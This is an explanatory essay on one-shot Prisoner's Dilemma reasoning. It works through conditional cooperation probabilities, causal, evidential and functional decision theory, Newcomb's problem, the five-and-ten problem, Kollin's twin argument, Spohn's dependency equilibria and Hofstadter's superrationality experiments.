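*A Case for Cooperation* illustrates the mixture with envelopes. Someone randomly puts a paper marked C or D in Alice's envelope, then tosses a weighted coin to decide whether Bob's gets the same letter or a random one. The envelopes travel a light year in opposite directions. When Alice opens hers and finds a C, she learns that Bob's is more likely to hold a C, though she hasn't affected it. A sceptic will object that Alice only finds out her letter, which is different from choosing it.

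The essay uses a number ρ to measure how closely the players' moves match, from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same). It sets q_C to (1 + ρ)/2 and q_D to (1 − ρ)/2. For positive ρ this is the mixture with *k* fixed at 1/2, so the threshold is again 3/7. These formulas make q_C and q_D add up to 1, so they can't describe an opponent that usually defects whatever the agent does, such as one with the pair (0.4, 0). The agent should still cooperate against that opponent.

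In *Other prespective on resolving the Prisoner's dilemma*, an oracle tells the agent whether the opponent will make the same move as the agent. Suppose the oracle answers yes and is right with probability *s* whichever move the agent makes. Then q_C is *s* and q_D is 1 − *s*, and by the same formula the agent should cooperate if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

### Players who randomise

So far the agent has chosen one move outright. When q_C and q_D are fixed, randomising can't beat the better move, because it only averages the two expected payoffs. But it can help if the opponent's probability of cooperating changes with the agent's own.

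*A Case for Cooperation* considers two players who arrive at the same probability of cooperating, *p*, and then randomise separately. Once *p* is given, the agent's actual move reveals nothing further about its opponent's, but in settling on *p* the agent is in effect setting it for both. With the usual payoffs each player expects

3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²,

which increases all the way to *p* = 1. They should both cooperate.

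If T is 8 instead of 5, the expected payoff is 1 + 6*p* − 4*p*², which is highest at *p* = 3/4. Each player then expects 3.25, more than the 3 from certain cooperation, because one of them will sometimes collect the 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma "pure" if R is at least the average of T and S, which rules out such cases. *A Case for Cooperation* reverses this inequality in its solution, so its formula gives a cooperation probability of 1.5 for the usual payoffs instead of the correct value of 1.

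### Four ways an opponent can respond

The mixture includes opponents that match the agent's move and opponents that ignore the agent, but leaves out any that tend to do the opposite. To include them, it helps to list every way the opponent's move can correspond to the agent's. In a game with two moves there are four: the opponent always cooperates, always defects, matches the agent's move or does the opposite.

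The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out these four response types for a version of the game in which one player moves first. In its example, taken from David Hume, two farmers have corn that ripens on different days. The first farmer decides whether to help his neighbour harvest, and the neighbour sees this choice before deciding whether to help him. The neighbour can plan to help regardless, to refuse regardless, to do as the first farmer did, or to do the opposite. Here are the first farmer's payoffs, using the usual numbers.

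| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Matches | Reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Gain from cooperating** | −2 | −1 | +2 | −5 |

Defecting no longer dominates, because it does worse in the third column. An agent that knew its opponent's type would cooperate only with a matcher. The philosopher Peter Danielson recommends this policy, which he calls "reciprocal cooperation".

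Hume's farmers still fail to help each other. A self-interested neighbour whose corn is already in has nothing to gain by returning the favour, so the first farmer should expect the second column and not help. When the players move at the same time, the opponent can't see the agent's move before choosing, so the four types describe only how the opponent's choice correlates with the agent's, whatever the reason. An exact copy of the agent counts as a matcher even though it hasn't seen the agent's move.

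Let *a*, *d*, *m* and *r* be the probabilities that the opponent always cooperates, always defects, matches and reverses. They add up to 1. An agent that cooperates meets cooperation from the first type and from matchers, and an agent that defects meets it from the first type and from reversers, so

q_C = *a* + *m* and q_D = *a* + *r*.

The dependence is *m* − *r*. Putting these into the rule 3q_C > 1 + 4q_D gives

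3*m* > 1 + *a* + 4*r*.

The weight on unconditional defectors, *d*, no longer appears in the formula, but only because the other three weights determine it. A larger *d* means less total weight on matchers, reversers and unconditional cooperators.

Reversers weaken the case for cooperation the most. An agent that cooperates with a reverser gets 0 instead of 5, and it takes two and a half matchers to offset that loss. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.4 to matching and 0.6 to unconditional defection. Cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting is worth 1, so it should cooperate. Shifting just 0.05 from unconditional defection to reversing raises the value of defecting to 1.2, which makes the two options equal. The thresholds of 1/3, 3/7 and 1/2 from the mixture therefore apply only if the agent ignores reversal.

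Different sets of weights can lead to the same choice. An agent with the pair (0.7, 0.2) may put 0.5 on matching, 0.2 on unconditional cooperation and 0.3 on unconditional defection, or it may put 0.7 on matching, 0.2 on reversing and 0.1 on unconditional defection. It should cooperate in both cases.

### Being unsure is not the same as expecting independence

In the June 2010 exchange, the critic objected that an agent that cooperates under complete uncertainty can be exploited. The formulas show what must be true for this objection to hold.

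Dominance applies only if q_C equals q_D, and treating them as equal assumes a definite view about how the opponent responds. An agent that knows neither number might think that q_C is probably higher, or that q_D is. So uncertainty about the opponent doesn't by itself justify defection. If the two differ, defecting may still be better, as it is when q_C = 0.5 and q_D = 0.3, but the agent has to calculate the expected payoffs to know.

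The agent also doesn't have to rule out independence. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the opponent is an exact copy of itself, with the pair (1, 0), or a stranger who cooperates with probability 0.4 whatever the agent does. Defection dominates against the stranger, but the agent doesn't know that it is facing the stranger. Its overall probabilities are the averages, 0.7 and 0.2, so it should cooperate.

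Averaging is correct because the expected payoffs are linear in q_C and q_D. An agent that is unsure which of several very different pairs is right should therefore act like one that is sure of their average. The *Appendix* similarly notes that a middling probability of complete entanglement is mathematically equivalent to a belief in partial entanglement. If the payoffs already express how much the agent values each result, uncertainty about its probabilities gives it no further reason to defect.

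It does follow that the agent can be exploited. When q_C = 0.7 and q_D = 0.2, an agent that cooperates will be the lone cooperator 30% of the time, but an agent that defects will end up in mutual defection 80% of the time and do worse on average. To argue that the agent should defect because it can be exploited, the critic would have to show that q_C is too low, given q_D, for cooperation to be the better choice, and the agent's uncertainty doesn't show that.

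*A Case for Cooperation* goes further, arguing that almost everything is correlated with almost everything else and that it would be "extremely improbable" for two players' choices to be perfectly independent. This may well be true, but it only establishes that q_C and q_D differ, and the usual payoffs require a difference of at least 1/3. If q_C is 0.5 and q_D is 0.4, the choices are dependent, but defecting still has the higher expected payoff, 2.6 compared with 1.5. A weak correlation would be enough only in a game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff very little compared with what it adds to the other player's.

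An economist friend of the essay's author called this motivated reasoning, because the agent wants its opponent to cooperate and so talks itself into expecting it. The author answers that the policy "wins at games". That is true if both players choose alike, but an agent that overestimates q_C will be a lone cooperator more often than it expected. The objection is fair against anyone who picks q_C because of the move it recommends, but it doesn't apply to an agent that sets its probabilities before applying the rule.

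### What a flat prior recommends

Suppose the agent tries not to favour any kind of opponent. It has no reason to think any of the four response types more likely than another, so it gives each a probability of 1/4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a principle of "indifference", though it applies the principle to an opponent's moves in another game.

With equal weights, q_C and q_D are both 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3. The agent thinks it as likely as not that the opponent's move will vary with its own, but the matchers and the reversers cancel out, so the recommendation is the same as if the agent had assumed the choices were independent.

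This is a serious problem for the argument that uncertainty doesn't justify defection. An agent may be certain that its opponent's choice depends on its own but have no idea in which direction. It then puts 1/2 on matching and 1/2 on reversing, so q_C and q_D are again both 1/2. Because the dependence is *m* − *r*, q_C and q_D are equal whenever matching and reversing get equal weight. An agent with this symmetrical ignorance should defect, by a margin of at least 1. This holds even if the agent doesn't know that q_C and q_D are equal, because its best estimates of them are equal.

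An agent that starts from pairs (q_C, q_D) instead of types should still defect if it treats every pair as equally likely, because both averages are then 1/2. Only a sixth of those pairs favour cooperating.

The agent should therefore cooperate only if its opponent is much more likely to match its move than to reverse it. The table shows how much more likely this must be, assuming the agent divides the probability it gives to unconditional opponents equally between those that cooperate and those that defect.

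| Total weight on unconditional opponents | Matching must exceed | Reversing must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

An agent that is certain its opponent will either match or reverse its choice should cooperate only if it thinks matching is more than 2.5 times as likely as reversing. If it instead assigns half its probability to unconditional opponents, as the flat prior does, matching must be more than 13 times as likely. If it assigns more than 4/7 to unconditional opponents, it should defect even if it rules out reversing.

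These conditions are demanding, but it isn't obvious that an agent that knows nothing should start with equal weights on these four types. It could just as well start from the mixture, in which the opponent either makes the same choice as the agent or chooses independently. With no reason to prefer either possibility, the agent sets *w* to 1/2, and with no idea how an independent opponent would behave, it sets *k* to 1/2. Then q_C is 0.75 and q_D is 0.25. Cooperating is worth 2.25 and defecting is worth 2, so the agent should cooperate.

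Both agents spread their probabilities evenly over what they took to be the possibilities, but they reach opposite conclusions. In terms of types, both assign 1/4 to unconditional cooperation and 1/4 to unconditional defection. The first agent splits the remaining 1/2 equally between matching and reversing, while the second assigns all of it to matching. Excluding reversers is as much an assumption about opponents as giving them a probability of 1/4. To justify it, an agent would need some reason to think that opponents who do the opposite of what it does are rare.

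## What "if I cooperate" means: causal, evidential and logical readings

To use the rule that it should cooperate when 3q_C exceeds 1 + 4q_D, an agent has to decide what "given that the agent cooperates" means. Two agents with the same evidence about an opponent can interpret that phrase differently, assign different values to q_C and q_D, and make different moves.

Suppose an agent plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy of itself. Whichever move the agent makes, the near-copy makes the same move 90% of the time. They play in separate rooms and can't communicate.

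Evidential decision theory treats the agent's own move as evidence about the opponent's. The agent supposes it has learned which move it makes, and estimates how likely the near-copy is to cooperate given that move. This gives q_C = 0.9 and q_D = 0.1, so cooperating is worth 2.7, defecting is worth 1.4, and the agent cooperates.

In causal decision theory, an agent judges a move by what it would cause. One standard method uses a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate a move, the agent cuts every arrow leading into its own action, sets the action to "cooperate" or "defect", and follows the arrows leading out. No arrow leads from the agent's action to the near-copy's move, so the probability that the near-copy cooperates is the same in both cases. If the agent initially thinks it is equally likely to make either move, that probability is 0.5, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting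 is worth 3. If the agent is nearly sure that it will cooperate, the probability is close to 0.9, but defecting is still worth more, at about 4.6 compared with 2.7.

In functional decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent supposes that its decision algorithm gives a different output. Anything that depends on this output then changes too, including the moves of other machines running the same algorithm. To use this logical reading, the agent needs to know why the near-copy matches it 90% of the time. If the near-copy runs the same algorithm and a faulty transmitter reverses its move one time in ten, then q_C is 0.9 and q_D is 0.1. But if the near-copy runs a different algorithm that happens to agree with the agent's 90% of the time, a different output from the agent's algorithm may not change the near-copy's move.

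| Reading | q_C | q_D | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Causal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Logical, same algorithm with a faulty transmitter | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Logical, separate algorithm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The logical reading is the hardest to make precise. A deterministic algorithm has only one possible output, so supposing a different one means supposing something logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They want the agent to use a graph in which the opponent's move depends on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness, but they know of no general way to derive such a graph from a description of the world. The agent would have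 to recognise its own algorithm even when it is written in another programming language, and would need a rule for how changing one algorithm's output affects others that only resemble it.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Philosophers were already arguing about the causal and evidential readings in connection with Newcomb's problem, in which a person gets an opaque box and may also take $1,000 from a transparent one. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected them to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Their choice can't change what is in the opaque box.

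Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that each prisoner faces this same choice. In his version, each prisoner can "rat" by taking $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other does not rat. Both get $1 million if neither rats and $1,000 if both do. If only one rats, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These payoffs make it a Prisoner's Dilemma. As in Newcomb's problem, each prisoner can take $1,000, and nothing they do now can affect whether they also receive $1 million.

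The remaining difference is that the million depends on a prediction in Newcomb's problem and on the other prisoner's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lewis argues that this difference is inessential. The prediction needn't come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided that the million depends on some process whose result could be used to predict the choice. One good process is to put a replica of the person in the same situation and see what it does. The other prisoner is already in the same situation, and so serves as a replica, though perhaps a poor one.

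An evidential reasoner would leave the thousand even with a poor replica. In millions of dollars, leaving it is worth q_C and taking it is worth q_D + 0.001, so the reasoner leaves it if q_C − q_D is more than 0.001. Lewis states this condition in terms of average reliability, which is the mean of the probability that the two choices match if the prisoner takes the thousand and the probability that they match if the prisoner leaves it. This average must be above 0.5005, slightly better than the 0.5 of a coin toss.

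With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same average must exceed about 0.71 if the opponent is equally likely to match either move. Many strangers would fall short of that, in which case the evidential and causal readings both recommend defecting. So whether the two readings disagree about an ordinary opponent depends on the payoffs.

Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand and to rat on one's partner, however alike the two prisoners are. The paper that introduced functional decision theory reaches the opposite conclusion for two psychological twins with the same payoffs. Heighn's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* presents that paper's version of the case, in which the twins know that they reason in the same way but decide in separate rooms. An agent following functional decision theory treats its reasoning as something both twins are carrying out, and cooperates because $1 million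 each is better than $1,000 each.

### The causal case for defecting against a copy

Lewis's argument for ratting is that taking the thousand doesn't affect whether the prisoner gets the million, so a prisoner who takes it is $1,000 better off than they would have been otherwise. The evidential reasoner can reply that people who leave the thousand usually end up richer. A causal theorist can accept this and explain that those people were more likely to have a partner who gave them a million, and that they would still have had another $1,000 if they had taken it.

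Suppose a friend who cares only about the agent's payoff can see the near-copy's move. Whichever move the friend sees, they would want the agent to defect. The agent knows this without hearing from the friend, so it seems odd for it to cooperate. This is the dominance argument again, now applied to an agent that knows about the 90% correlation.

The causal theorist can also point to cases in which conditioning on one's own act clearly gives bad advice. Lewis called such conditioning "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with an artificial agent that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal, then sends a demand for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is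 a scandal and the agent would refuse. The researcher explains all of this in the demand.

An evidential agent that receives the demand pays, because given that it pays, there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million instead of $150 million. But the payment never prevents a scandal. An agent with this policy receives the demand in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, and loses an average of $100.2 million across all cases. An agent that refuses receives the demand only when there is a scandal, and loses an average of $0.6 million.

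This is a strong objection to using evidential probabilities everywhere, but it doesn't show that an agent should defect against its near-copy. Agents that pay the researcher do worse on average, while agents that cooperate with near-copies do better. On the logical reading, an agent can refuse to pay because the scandal doesn't depend on its algorithm, and still cooperate with a near-copy because they both run the same algorithm.

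Causal reasoning can also lose money. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher will release a computer virus only if nearly certain that the agent would pay $100 million to stop it. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than the $150 million in damage it would do, so a causal agent pays. The researcher knows this and releases the virus, but would not have released it if the agent would have refused to pay.

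The timing of the decision matters for copies too. Soares and Fallenstein accept that someone who can reprogram an agent after it has been copied but before it moves should make it defect, because the copy won't change. Someone writing a program that will later play against its own copy should make it cooperate. The dispute is over whether an agent deciding for itself is more like the person reprogramming it or the person writing the original program.

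Leslie (1991) rejects the causal theorist's view. He imagines a universe whose other half contains his exact double, so that if he throws a stone, the double throws one too. He can't cause the double's throw, but he can make certain that it happens, which he calls "quasi-causing". Leslie considers this just as good as true causation for getting things done. A causal theorist would answer that Leslie's throw only reveals what the double was going to do. The two sides agree on all the facts about the other half of the universe, so those facts can't settle the dispute.

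### An agent that knows what it will do

The evidential reading gives no value for q_C if the agent is certain that it will defect, because cooperating then has probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain a related difficulty using the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own code and its environment's code, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of what each choice pays. If it finds one showing that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

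This agent takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though it seems bound to take the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic a false condition implies anything. A proof of P would therefore make P true. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, it can prove the statement itself. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it.

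The same thing can happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose the agent cooperates unless it can prove that it gets more by defecting, and consider the statement "if I defect I get 1, and if I cooperate I get 0". If the agent finds a proof of this statement, it and its copy both defect and get 1, which makes the first half true. The second half is true because neither cooperates. By the same theorem the proof exists, so an agent that searches for long enough defects against its own copy. In effect, it has concluded that q_C is 0, when cooperating would have given it 3.

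Soares and Fallenstein avoid this with an agent that goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the payoff being considered. Against an exact copy, it finds no proof that either move leads to 5, then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 3. A proof that it won't cooperate would also prove that cooperating leads to 5, since a false condition implies anything, and the agent would then cooperate and contradict the proof. The method requires an impossible machine that can always tell whether a proof exists. It also fails against the near-copy, because with a 10% chance of a mismatch, the agent can't prove that it will get any particular payoff.

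Real agents are never quite certain what they will do, but this uncertainty often doesn't protect them from error, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) web version of Demski and Garrabrant's survey explains. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%. The source of the uncertainty can also mislead the agent. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays have hit its hardware. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has been damaged and needs a reset, so the action looks bad.

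### Learning by occasional random moves

An agent might instead test the moves it normally rejects. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that repeatedly faces the five-and-ten problem and gets its probabilities from a logical inductor's market. A wealthy trader can bet that taking the $10 would pay nothing. The bet is void if the agent doesn't take the $10, so the trader loses no money and the agent continues to take the $5.

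The fix is to make the agent take each action at random a small fraction of the time. The misleading trader then loses money whenever the agent randomly takes the $10, and the agent eventually learns to take it nearly every time it isn't acting at random. One drawback is that some actions are disastrous even if taken only once, and an agent that makes many decisions will eventually take one of them.

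An agent that learns from random moves also draws the wrong conclusion about an opponent that tries to predict it. Suppose a similarly powerful opponent predicts the agent's move and copies it, and both start by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee a random defection, so it cooperates and the agent gets 5 instead of 3. After enough random defections, the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to predict defection and defects too, so when the agent occasionally cooperates at random, it gets 0 instead of 1.

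In the agent's records, its move always appears to make no difference, even though the opponent is trying to imitate it. While both usually cooperate, the opponent still cooperates when the agent randomly defects, so q_D appears close to 1. Once both usually defect, the opponent still defects when the agent randomly cooperates, so q_C appears close to 0. The agent started with the evidential reading, but its random moves have broken the connection between its move and the opponent's, which the conditional probabilities were meant to measure. This wouldn't happen if the opponent could predict the random moves too.

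A commenter on Garrabrant's post pointed out that stricter requirements on the market's treatment of logic would solve this version of the five-and-ten problem without random moves. That helps when the agent can prove what each action leads to, but Garrabrant was interested in cases where it has to generalise from experience. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent that doesn't use random moves, but it can be too optimistic. It will keep pressing a button that shocks it because one of its models always predicts that the next press will turn out better.

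### A twin that doesn't run quite the same algorithm

The logical reading seems to avoid these problems, at least if the near-copy runs the agent's own algorithm. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Sylvester Kollin argues that real twins rarely run the same algorithm, because no physical agent can carry out functional or updateless decision theory perfectly. Each agent has to approximate the theory using shortcuts and limited computing time, and two agents will probably do this differently.

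Suppose each player's approximation gives the ideal theory's recommendation 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their moves then match about 90% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Neither player knows whether the ideal theory recommends cooperation or defection, and each thinks the two are equally likely.

An agent that conditions on its own move gets q_C of about 0.9 and q_D of about 0.1, so it cooperates. Its cooperation is evidence that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, and therefore that the other player will cooperate too. But an agent that supposes a different output for its own algorithm changes only its own approximation. The ideal theory and the other player's approximation stay the same, so q_C and q_D are both 0.5 and the agent defects. In Kollin's view, functional decision theory then treats a similar twin much as causal decision theory treats an exact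 copy.

Kollin considers several ways out. One is for the agent to give some probability to both players using exactly the same approximation. For this to work with the usual payoffs, the probability must be at least 1/3, and Kollin thinks it would be far lower because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. Another is that the players might approximate the theory in hard cases but follow it exactly in simple ones, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kollin answers that they would have to agree on exactly which cases are simple, because he treats an algorithm as a complete table of situations and moves, and two algorithms that differ in even one entry are distinct.

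Another proposal is for each agent to imagine that it is running the ideal theory, on which the other agent's approximation depends. But if each agent knows that the other is imagining this too, it expects the other to cooperate and has a reason to defect, so both defect.

Kollin doesn't claim that conditioning guarantees cooperation. If two agents start from different principles instead of approximating a common ideal, their choices may be only weakly correlated. Limited agents may also fail to notice a correlation, or the agent may learn something that removes it. In the example above, the correlation favours cooperation only while the agent doesn't know what the ideal theory recommends. If the agent learns that the theory recommends cooperating, the other player will cooperate 95% of the time whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 2.85 and defecting 4.8, so an agent that conditions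 on its own move defects too.

A commenter replied that Kollin takes the rules for drawing logical graphs too seriously. On this view, a "logical node", the point in the graph that stands for an algorithm, is a practical device for modelling what happens when the agent decides. Agents can draw different graphs depending on what they care about. An agent could therefore use one node for the reasoning it shares with its twin, even if their programs differ elsewhere.

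This is a good answer to the claim that any difference between two algorithms cuts the connection. Two programs that differ only in how they play chess can still decide what to do in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the same way. But the agent has to decide how much of the reasoning is shared. If it thinks that shared reasoning settles both moves with probability 0.8, and that the twin otherwise tosses a coin, then q_C is 0.9 and q_D is 0.1, and it cooperates. If it lowers the 0.8 to 0.2, q_C is 0.6 and q_D is 0.4, and it defects. The commenter's proposal allows either graph and gives no rule for choosing between them.

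Kollin thinks there is no neutral way to rank decision theories, because each is correct by its own standard. But he concludes that someone who wants an updateless agent to cooperate reliably with similar opponents has a reason to prefer conditional probabilities.

### Putting the dependence into the equilibrium

In the exchange of June 2010, the critic relied on Nash equilibrium and the defender on conditional probabilities. Defining equilibrium in terms of conditional probabilities combines the two. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had this idea in the early 1980s but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. His *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) defends it as a way to make cooperation rational in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

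In a dependency equilibrium, both players accept the same probabilities for the game's four possible results, and these determine q_C and q_D for each player. Every move with a positive probability must also give the player at least as high an expected payoff, conditional on making it, as any other move. Every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium in which the players' choices are independent, but some dependency equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

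Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibria in 1974, but they don't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator picks a pair of moves at random and privately tells each player which to make, and neither player can gain by disobeying if the other player's probabilities stay the same. A player told to cooperate does better by defecting, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus explain that correlated equilibrium breaks the dependence between the players' moves to look for a better move, while dependency equilibrium looks for one within that dependence.

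Spohn calculates the equilibria for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The same method works for 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let both players cooperate with probability *x*. If *x* is between 0 and 1, each player sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, so the two moves must have equal expected payoffs: 3q_C = 1 + 4q_D. The two conditional probabilities must also average out to *x*, which means that *x*q_C + (1 − *x*)q_D = *x*. Solving these equations gives

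q_C = (1 + 3*x*) / (3 + *x*) and q_D = 2*x* / (3 + *x*).

| Probability that each player cooperates | q_C | q_D | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 2.14 |
| close to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both dependency equilibria, and a range of others lies between them. Some equilibria are unequal. With Spohn's payoffs, one player can cooperate with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, for expected payoffs of 1 and 2 respectively. The first player can't do worse than this in any dependency equilibrium, because Spohn and colleagues prove that each player gets at least the best payoff they could guarantee by themselves, which is 1 here.

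The near-copy's pair of 0.9 and 0.1 falls outside this range, because cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting only 1.4. If both players know this, neither should ever defect, so they reach the equilibrium where both cooperate for certain. But defection then has probability zero, so q_D is undefined, just as it is for an agent that knows its own move.

Spohn handles this with a series of cases in which every outcome has a positive probability and defection becomes less and less likely. He defines q_D as the limit of the conditional probability. If the rare defections always come in pairs, q_D is 0, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. If the players defect independently, q_D is 1 and defecting is worth 5. For mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, Spohn requires only that some suitable series exists, and the one with paired defections is enough. Garrabrant's exploring agent learned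 to defect because its random defections were independent.

Portakal and Windisch (2024) note that earlier work on the geometry of dependency equilibria left out cases with zero probabilities, and they give two general definitions that cover them. But the players still have to decide which moves would go together if one of them made a move that neither expects.

Spohn admits that dependency equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense", since each player's choice appears to influence the other's. He answers that correlated choices can have a common cause. Spohn and colleagues give the example of the two criminals in the original prisoner's dilemma story, who have had many chances to influence each other's thinking during a long career together. Each can keep the resulting beliefs after the police separate them, without thinking that a choice in one cell affects the choice in the other.

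A causal theorist can accept this and still defect, because a common cause in the past gives one prisoner no influence over the other's choice now. Spohn himself says that the players are free to break the "entanglement", in which case they defect. His proposal therefore shows how cooperation can be rational for players who keep their conditional beliefs, but not that they must keep those beliefs.

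The definition also doesn't determine what those beliefs should be. Spohn and colleagues leave open how players should choose among equilibria, but point out that players would have to cooperate if they always chose an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. Without such an extra rule, two players who both satisfy the definition can cooperate for certain, defect for certain, or do anything in between.

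## Where beliefs about an opponent's response come from

A dependency equilibrium takes the players' conditional probabilities as given, and so does the rule that an agent should cooperate when 3q_C exceeds 1 + 4q_D. To use the rule, the agent has to estimate q_C and q_D. It can treat its own reasoning as a sample of its opponent's, or look at how earlier opponents responded. Against a person, it can also consider why people cooperate.

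### Reasoning that everyone shares

Hofstadter compares the Prisoner's Dilemma to an arithmetic problem. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both divide 507 by 13. Neither affects the other, but if both calculate correctly, both write 39. If the girl first writes 49 and then corrects it, she changes her mind about what the boy wrote, but she doesn't imagine that her correction changed his answer.

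Hofstadter thinks rational players are in the same position. If reason alone determines the right move, they will all make the same one, so each should cooperate. He calls players who reason this way superrational. They are rational, count on the others to be rational, count on the others to count on this, and so on.

He also argues that a defector's hope is self-defeating. Suppose you are going to one concert and want your friend Jane to go to another on the same night and describe it to you. You would trust her description because she has exactly your taste, but this also means she will choose the same concert as you. A defector similarly hopes that the other player will cooperate, while relying on an argument for defecting that should convince them both.

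The arithmetic comparison supports the claim that ideal reasoners will agree, but it doesn't show what they will agree on. A causal theorist can say that defection is the rational choice for every player, just as 507 divided by 13 is 39 even if both pupils would prefer 49. Hofstadter argues from agreement to cooperation by comparing a player's payoff if everyone's reasoning leads to cooperation with the payoff if it leads to defection. This is the evidential reading, with q_C = 1 and q_D = 0.

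### Twenty friends

Hofstadter tried the argument on 20 friends in 1983. Each was to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) once, and that choice would apply in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other 19. *Scientific American* paid the usual payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. He told them not to consult anyone and to aim for as much money as possible rather than to beat the others.

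Douglas Hofstadter expected most of the 20 players in his Prisoner's Dilemma experiment to cooperate. Instead, 14 defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Most of the defectors he quotes gave some version of the dominance argument. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision, but concluded that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's and that he might as well treat theirs as fixed.

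Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's approach. He assumed that the others were thinking as he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating. His prediction was accurate, but he used only his inclinations as evidence about the others, and he kept the prediction fixed while he compared his two moves.

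Hofstadter chose these friends for their intelligence, and most of them still rejected or overlooked the argument. That is evidence against assuming that a clever stranger will be superrational. It doesn't refute the claim about ideal reasoners, since Hofstadter can say that his friends weren't superrational.

An agent predicting a stranger's choice must decide how much weight to give its own choice as evidence. Hofstadter compares this to forecasting an election from early returns. His first seven replies were five defections and two cooperations, which would suggest about 14 defections and 6 cooperations among all 20 participants. The forecast works because people under similar pressures tend to divide in similar proportions, even though the first seven didn't influence the other 13.

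An agent can treat its own choice as one observation of how players choose. Suppose it considers every share of cooperators from 0 to 1 equally likely, so its initial estimate of the share is 1/2. By Bayes' theorem, observing one cooperation raises the estimate to 2/3, and observing one defection lowers it to 1/3. The probability that the opponent cooperates is therefore 2/3 if the agent cooperates (q_C) and 1/3 if it defects (q_D). Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting about 2.33, so the agent should defect.

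Evidence about other players weakens the connection between an agent's own choice and what it expects its opponent to do. An agent that has heard Hofstadter's first seven replies and then adds its own move gets q_C = 0.4 and q_D = 0.3, because one more observation matters less when there are already seven. Cooperating is then worth 1.2 and defecting 2.2. The agent's own choice is stronger evidence only if it starts out believing that players will mostly choose alike, even if it doesn't know which way. Hofstadter's argument assumes the extreme case, in which either everyone cooperates or no one does.

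### A lottery that nobody could win

Hofstadter also considered a game in which nobody wins if everyone makes the same choice. In his "Platonia Dilemma", a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to any one of 20 rational thinkers who is the only one to send a telegram. Superrational players therefore each roll a 20-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. Someone then wins about 38% of the time, and each player's chance of winning is just under 2%.

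Besides this thought experiment, Hofstadter ran a similar real contest, the "Luring Lottery." Anyone could enter, and a single postcard could request any number of entries. The prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries. Hofstadter guessed that 10,000 readers had thought seriously about it. If each had rolled a 6,667-sided die and sent one entry only if a particular face came up, the prize would have averaged nearly $520,000.

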